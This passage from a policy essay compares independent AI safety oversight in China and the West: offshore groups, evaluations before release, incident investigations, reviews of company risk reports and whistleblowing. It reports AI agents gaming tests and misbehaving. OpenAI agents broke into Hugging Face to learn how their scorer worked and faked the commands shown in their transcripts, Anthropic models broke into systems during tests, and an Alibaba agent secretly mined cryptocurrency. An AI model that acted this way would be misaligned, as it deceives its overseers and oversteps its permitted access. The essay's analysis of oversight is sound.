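These laws leave room for reading groups and research on public models. AI Safety Hong Kong says that it works within them, publishes its materials and does not lobby. The risk would begin if, for example, an engineer in Shenzhen told the group about an unpublished accident with an AI agent. If the group passed this on to METR or CAISI, the authorities could treat the information as a state secret. The 2024 law provides a defence for revealing a serious threat to public safety, but the group would have to show that the public interest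 clearly outweighed keeping the secret, and few volunteers with jobs in banking would want to rely on that defence in court.

### Singapore's interest in neutrality

Singapore's government could also restrict such groups under its Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021, which lets officials designate people and organisations as "politically significant". Those designated must disclose large foreign donations, and officials can impose tighter restrictions on them. A group is unlikely to be designated for publishing jailbreak results for Qwen, but much more likely to be if it takes American money to campaign for a Singaporean ban on Chinese models.

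The government has also acted against an academic. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor who specialised in US-China relations. It accused him of working with intelligence agents from a foreign country, which it did not name, to influence Singapore's policies. Huang denied the accusation. A safety researcher who briefs officials from several governments would be wise to keep careful records of who paid for the work.

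Singapore gains influence by hosting both sides. More than 100 experts from 11 countries helped write its 2025 list of safety research priorities, the Singapore Consensus, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*. Ministers would not want a foreign-funded group to make Singapore look like a base for attacks on Chinese companies. If one did, officials could quietly withdraw support for its events or refuse work passes. No such case involving an AI safety group is publicly known.

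### Meetings or model tests

The groups' records so far suggest that offshore bases are mainly useful for bringing people together. SASH, Concordia's Singapore office and AI Safety Hong Kong have organised events, training and reports. None of them is known to run its own regular tests of Chinese models from either city. But Chinese and Western scientists do not always need neutral ground to meet. The five International Dialogues on AI Safety took place in Britain, Italy and mainland China, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

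But neither place's laws prevent a group from testing open-weight models, and the cost is manageable. At roughly $25 an hour for a server with eight advanced chips, SASH's $30,000 computing allowance would pay for about seven weeks of continuous use. Singapore has an advantage in access to computing because American chip controls treat Hong Kong like the mainland. Four researchers on the minimum salary for an Employment Pass would cost about $210,000 a year, though good ones would expect considerably more.

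The case for basing testers in Singapore is less obvious, because people in London or Berkeley can download the same weights, and Concordia already publishes scores for Chinese models from Beijing. One good reason is that a Singapore group that found a dangerous ability in a Chinese model could tell the developer and several governments the same day, without waiting for Beijing's permission.

This advantage conflicts with employing mainland researchers. They would bring language skills and contacts at Chinese companies, but they and their families would also face the greatest risk if Beijing objected to a report. A Singapore group might have to give its most sensitive tests to other staff, or leave its mainland employees' names off the results. It would then use their contacts and expertise less than it had hoped.

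The papers from SASH's first fellowship should provide some early evidence. It would be encouraging if one named a Chinese model that had failed a serious test, particularly if a mainland co-author could later visit home and leave again. A funder could learn more by paying a Singapore team for two years to test every major open-weight Chinese model within a month of its release. The team should report how many mainland researchers applied, how many turned down jobs because of the border rules, and whether officials in either country asked it to change a report. If it published on time with mainland staff, that would be strong evidence that these cities can host safety work as well as meetings.

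## Which roles remain unfilled

China has many people who test models, write safety papers and train students, so the shortage of independent organisations matters much less for these roles than for some others.

| Role | Who does it abroad | Who comes closest in China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release with deep access | METR; the British and American government institutes | Outside firms that developers choose; the Cyberspace Administration, mainly for content | A tester with the right to publish |
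| Investigating incidents | METR and Redwood Research | Regulators, the police and the national computer emergency response centre | Published findings from outsiders |
| Checking a company's risk claims | METR | Concordia AI and university groups | Detailed claims to check |
| Helping whistleblowers and bringing lawsuits | Specialist nonprofits, lawyers and journalists | Official tip lines, prosecutors and individual plaintiffs | Help for insiders whom the regulator ignores |
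| Criticising companies and officials | The Future of Life Institute, campaigners and the press | Concordia's test scores and academic papers | Criticism of decisions, not just of models |
| Pursuing unpopular research for years | Redwood Research and similar nonprofits | Professors and Beijing's superalignment laboratory | Jobs outside the academic career ladder |
| Making grants and training newcomers | Coefficient Giving and MATS | Tsinghua's safety hub | Grants to people without a university post |

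### Testing before release

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

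Chinese developers have also started to give outsiders early access to their models. Zhipu's security partners examined GLM-5.3 before its weights were released, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4 Pro. But in both cases the developer picked the testers, and neither developer is known to have promised them the right to publish a bad result. The four companies that took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were all American.

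Zhipu could narrow this gap fairly easily by naming its partners before its next major release and announcing that each may publish its conclusions, apart from details that would help an attacker. A partner that wanted more business from Zhipu might still soften its criticism, but readers would know whom to ask.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

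OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another on an improvised message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing because three people could not have read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments. The OpenAI model that helped them read the transcripts was one of the two models that carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

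The investigators found that a fault in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and that these agents were looking for a way to cheat. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Some also learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small experiments. This matters to any company that reads transcripts to catch misbehaving agents.

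The outsiders improved the investigation by questioning the evidence OpenAI gave them. On their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They asked how OpenAI had chosen them and pointed out what was missing. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the message board.

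OpenAI still set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact anything not already public. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their editing decisions.

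Shortly before the investigation began, METR had argued that outsiders should get broader access than this. It wanted them to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, The Decoder reported. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR, so journalists had two versions to compare. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI had not disclosed.

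Preparing for an outside review can itself turn up problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

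### The same break-in at a Chinese developer

If Alibaba's agents broke into a logistics company in Wuhan during a similar test, the Chinese government would probably hear about it sooner than the American government would hear about an American case. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. The company must also submit an analysis of the causes within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

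The authorities could then demand everything METR received and much that it did not, including the model itself, and could order Alibaba to stop running the agents. China also has suitable investigators. The national computer emergency response centre has expertise in break-ins, and the Fudan researchers who studied how models fake good behaviour in tests could help interpret the agents' reasoning. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has the skills, although it develops models that compete with Alibaba's.

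But the reporting rules do not require anyone to publish the findings, and no Chinese authority is known to have released an investigation like METR's. Alibaba would probably issue a statement, but nobody outside the company and the government could check it. The public would be more likely to learn more if the victim were abroad, because the victim could publish its own account of the attack, as Hugging Face did.

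American law does not guarantee publication either. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it keeps those reports out of the public record and plans to release only anonymised summaries. The public knows about the reasoning of OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave METR access and METR insisted on publishing, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

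Chinese developers sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. In a technical paper posted at the end of December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba described one that occurred while they were training an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from their servers, which they first took for an ordinary security problem. They then matched the alerts to the training records and found that the agent, without being asked, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used their chips to mine cryptocurrency.

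This candid and useful disclosure is good evidence that Chinese researchers can publish embarrassing facts about their own agents, but it took up only a short passage in a long paper about training methods. No outsider is known to have examined the records, so readers can't tell how often the agent did this or whether the researchers missed anything.

Chinese officials also warn the public about risky products. According to The Cognitive Revolution, they issued a security warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, within weeks of it becoming a craze. A warning like this is easier to publish than an account of what went wrong inside a leading Chinese company, and OpenClaw did not come from such a company.

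The Cyberspace Administration could close much of this gap, without any new nonprofits, by publishing even a two-page summary of one serious AI incident each year, naming the company and the cause.

### Checking what a company claims

The second METR case needed far less access. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report. They ran no tests of their own and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

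The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they judged its argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples, absent from the public one, that made the company's monitoring look weaker, so an outsider who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

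A Chinese reviewer could do the same work with one confidential document and a few weeks. Concordia AI and several universities have people who could do it, but there is hardly anything to review. Chinese developers file long safety reports with the regulator, but these mostly concern content, and none of the developers is known to have written a detailed argument that its models will not escape control. The closest public document is Tencent's 81-page description of Hy4. Concordia could publish a critique of it next month without asking anyone for access, and Tencent's reaction would be informative.

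Repeated reviews can also change what a company writes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research, then published a second review that took account of revisions it expected Anthropic to make. In the autumn, with much deeper access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

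### How much the Western checks are worth

A defender of the Chinese system could fairly say that independent evaluators produce only well-informed opinions. METR had access to OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation and could not have delayed a model's release, whereas the Cyberspace Administration held back a whole industry for about six months in 2023.

Some Western critics are harsher. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it rents space in a building where some of the companies' employees also work. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

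The criticism about authority is correct. The criticism about social ties is more debatable, because few people understand these systems well and most of them know one another. A Chinese evaluator would have the same problem, since many of its staff would have studied with people who now run AI companies.

Redaction is another weakness. When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, it gave up its veto and promised to require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customers' data and the design of its models. But Anthropic could still remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence might help competitors. The agreement for that assessment may predate the new terms. If Anthropic redacts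 later reports as heavily, its October promise will have made little difference.

METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. When the Cyberspace Administration approves a Chinese model, readers do not know what evidence it saw or whether any of its experts disagreed.

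China's arrangement is better for stopping a product that officials already consider dangerous, while the American one is better for exposing weak company reassurances, including those officials have missed. Neither country has an evaluator that can both publish its findings and stop a release. China could create one by letting its regulator publish more, which might be easier than it would be for the US to give METR legal powers.

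### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

An employee who believes a developer is hiding a danger may be the only person able to reveal it. In 2024, leaked documents showed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The company dropped the policy within days of press reports. California has since barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers, and several nonprofits help AI workers find lawyers and decide what they can lawfully disclose.

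China also encourages whistleblowing, but only to the government. In 2019 the State Council called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. The market regulator pays up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for tips in fields such as food and drug safety. An engineer who knew a company had faked its filing tests could report it to the Cyberspace Administration, which would have good reason to take the report seriously.

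The engineer would have fewer options if the regulator already knew about the problem and had done nothing. There is no nonprofit to consult and hardly any independent press to approach, and taking internal records to a foreign organisation such as METR could be a crime. Chinese law might not protect the engineer's job either. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have criticised Alibaba for retaliating against a whistleblower.

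Some people publish anonymously instead. In July 2025 someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted an account on the American code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as Huawei's own. Huawei denied copying. The dispute was about honesty and credit, but someone could warn about a dangerous model in the same way. Without an intermediary to check the author's identity and documents, readers would have to guess whether to believe the warning.

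Lawsuits can force companies to disclose information they would not volunteer. In the United States, parents who sue a chatbot developer over a child's suicide can demand its internal documents. Chinese courts hear cases against technology companies and sometimes rule against them, but plaintiffs have much weaker rights to see the other side's files. Even a successful case over a chatbot might therefore reveal little about what the developer knew.

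China also limits who can sue on behalf of the public. Under its personal information law, prosecutors, certain consumer organisations and bodies designated by the Cyberspace Administration may bring such cases. A new AI safety group would not qualify unless the regulator designated it.

Environmental groups have more freedom. Since 2015, registered nonprofits with five years of environmental work have been able to sue polluters. Friends of Nature, a Beijing group, won the first case under that rule, over an illegal quarry in Fujian. A similar rule for AI might be acceptable to the government because it would let nonprofits challenge companies but not the state. But it would help only groups that had managed to register.

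### Public criticism

In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic, ranging from its spending on AI that speeds up AI research to a letter to Congress that played down break-ins by its models. In a long reply, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended most of the decisions but conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters better, including the letter. He also wrote that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

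Amodei lost little by being gracious, and Anthropic did not reverse its main policies. But the exchange put his reasons on the record, where critics can hold him to them. No Chinese safety group has had a comparable public exchange with the head of a leading Chinese developer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews. Wang thinks Chinese founders keep quiet about the larger questions because they have seen what happens to executives who seem too independent. If she is right, a Chinese critic might struggle to get an answer even from a company that had a good one.

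Criticising officials is the least filled role, for the same political reasons that keep people from campaigning against surveillance. If the regulator approved a dangerous model, only another official would currently be well placed to ask why.

### Unpopular research, grants and training

Chinese universities produce plenty of safety research, but there is a gap for ideas that might take ten years, might fail, and would look strange on a professor's CV. In July 2026, for example, Labenz asked repeatedly whether anyone was trying to give an AI system a character rooted in Confucian thought, much as Anthropic uses a written "constitution" to shape its models' values. He found nobody. One professor said that his generation were all engineers and that none of them had really studied philosophy.

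China is the obvious place to try the idea, though it may be a bad one. It would need a team of philosophers and engineers that no university department would naturally hire. The science foundation's grants for controversial projects could fund the work for up to five years if a qualified researcher at an eligible institution applied, whereas an American with the same idea could look for one sympathetic donor.

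Training is better covered, since Tsinghua's hub and the university groups can teach far more people than MATS does, and Concordia and the Singapore fellowship provide contacts abroad. But newcomers who don't want to work for a university, the state or a developer have nowhere to go afterwards. A fund that paid 20 people a year to work independently would cost perhaps 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but it would first need a lawful way to pay people who belong to no institution.

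### Who bears the cost

Chinese users are probably the best protected of those affected. The services they use have filters, and the regulator can withdraw a product in China. They are less protected when the regulator makes a mistake or has reasons not to admit that something went wrong. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot could complain and might win compensation, but would be unlikely to find out whether the company had ignored earlier cases.

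Foreign users of open-weight models are more exposed. A software company in São Paulo that builds an agent on a Chinese model has no relationship with the Chinese regulator and will not hear what the model's developer reported to the regulator. If the model had tried to break out of its servers during training, the company might learn this only from a paper like the one about ROME. Users of closed American models also depend on what developers choose to disclose, but a developer can correct a closed model after release.

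The United States and China agreed at their May 2026 summit to cooperate on AI "guardrails". If they went further and promised to tell each other within a week whenever an AI agent escaped its developer's control, each government would want to know whether the other was leaving out incidents.

Beijing would start negotiations with an advantage, because Chinese officials can read METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, its doubts about Anthropic's risk report and the arguments of people who distrust METR. American officials have no such material about Alibaba or DeepSeek. Wang makes the related point that Washington brings a noisy domestic debate to the negotiations, while Beijing brings a single position that may leave out what many Chinese people worry about.

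The absence of independent evaluators could also hurt China. If Alibaba had suffered no serious incidents, Beijing would find that hard to prove, because nobody outside the government and the company could confirm it. American politicians who already want to keep Chinese models out would assume there had been incidents. A trusted Chinese evaluator would therefore be useful to the Chinese government, at least when its findings were favourable.

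An agreement might need an independent organisation on only one side. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental nonprofit, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The academy was a state body, but the instruments gave American scientists data they could analyse themselves. If both governments allowed it, METR and Shanghai AI Laboratory could try something similar by examining one past incident in each country, with the same questions and the same right to publish.

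No evaluator in China or the United States could certify today that a model is safe from loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

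For now, an agreement would have to rest on simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran a particular test, kept its transcripts or reported an incident on time. Chinese state institutes could collect that evidence. Foreign governments would be more likely to believe it if the institutes had already published something a leading Chinese company wanted to keep quiet.
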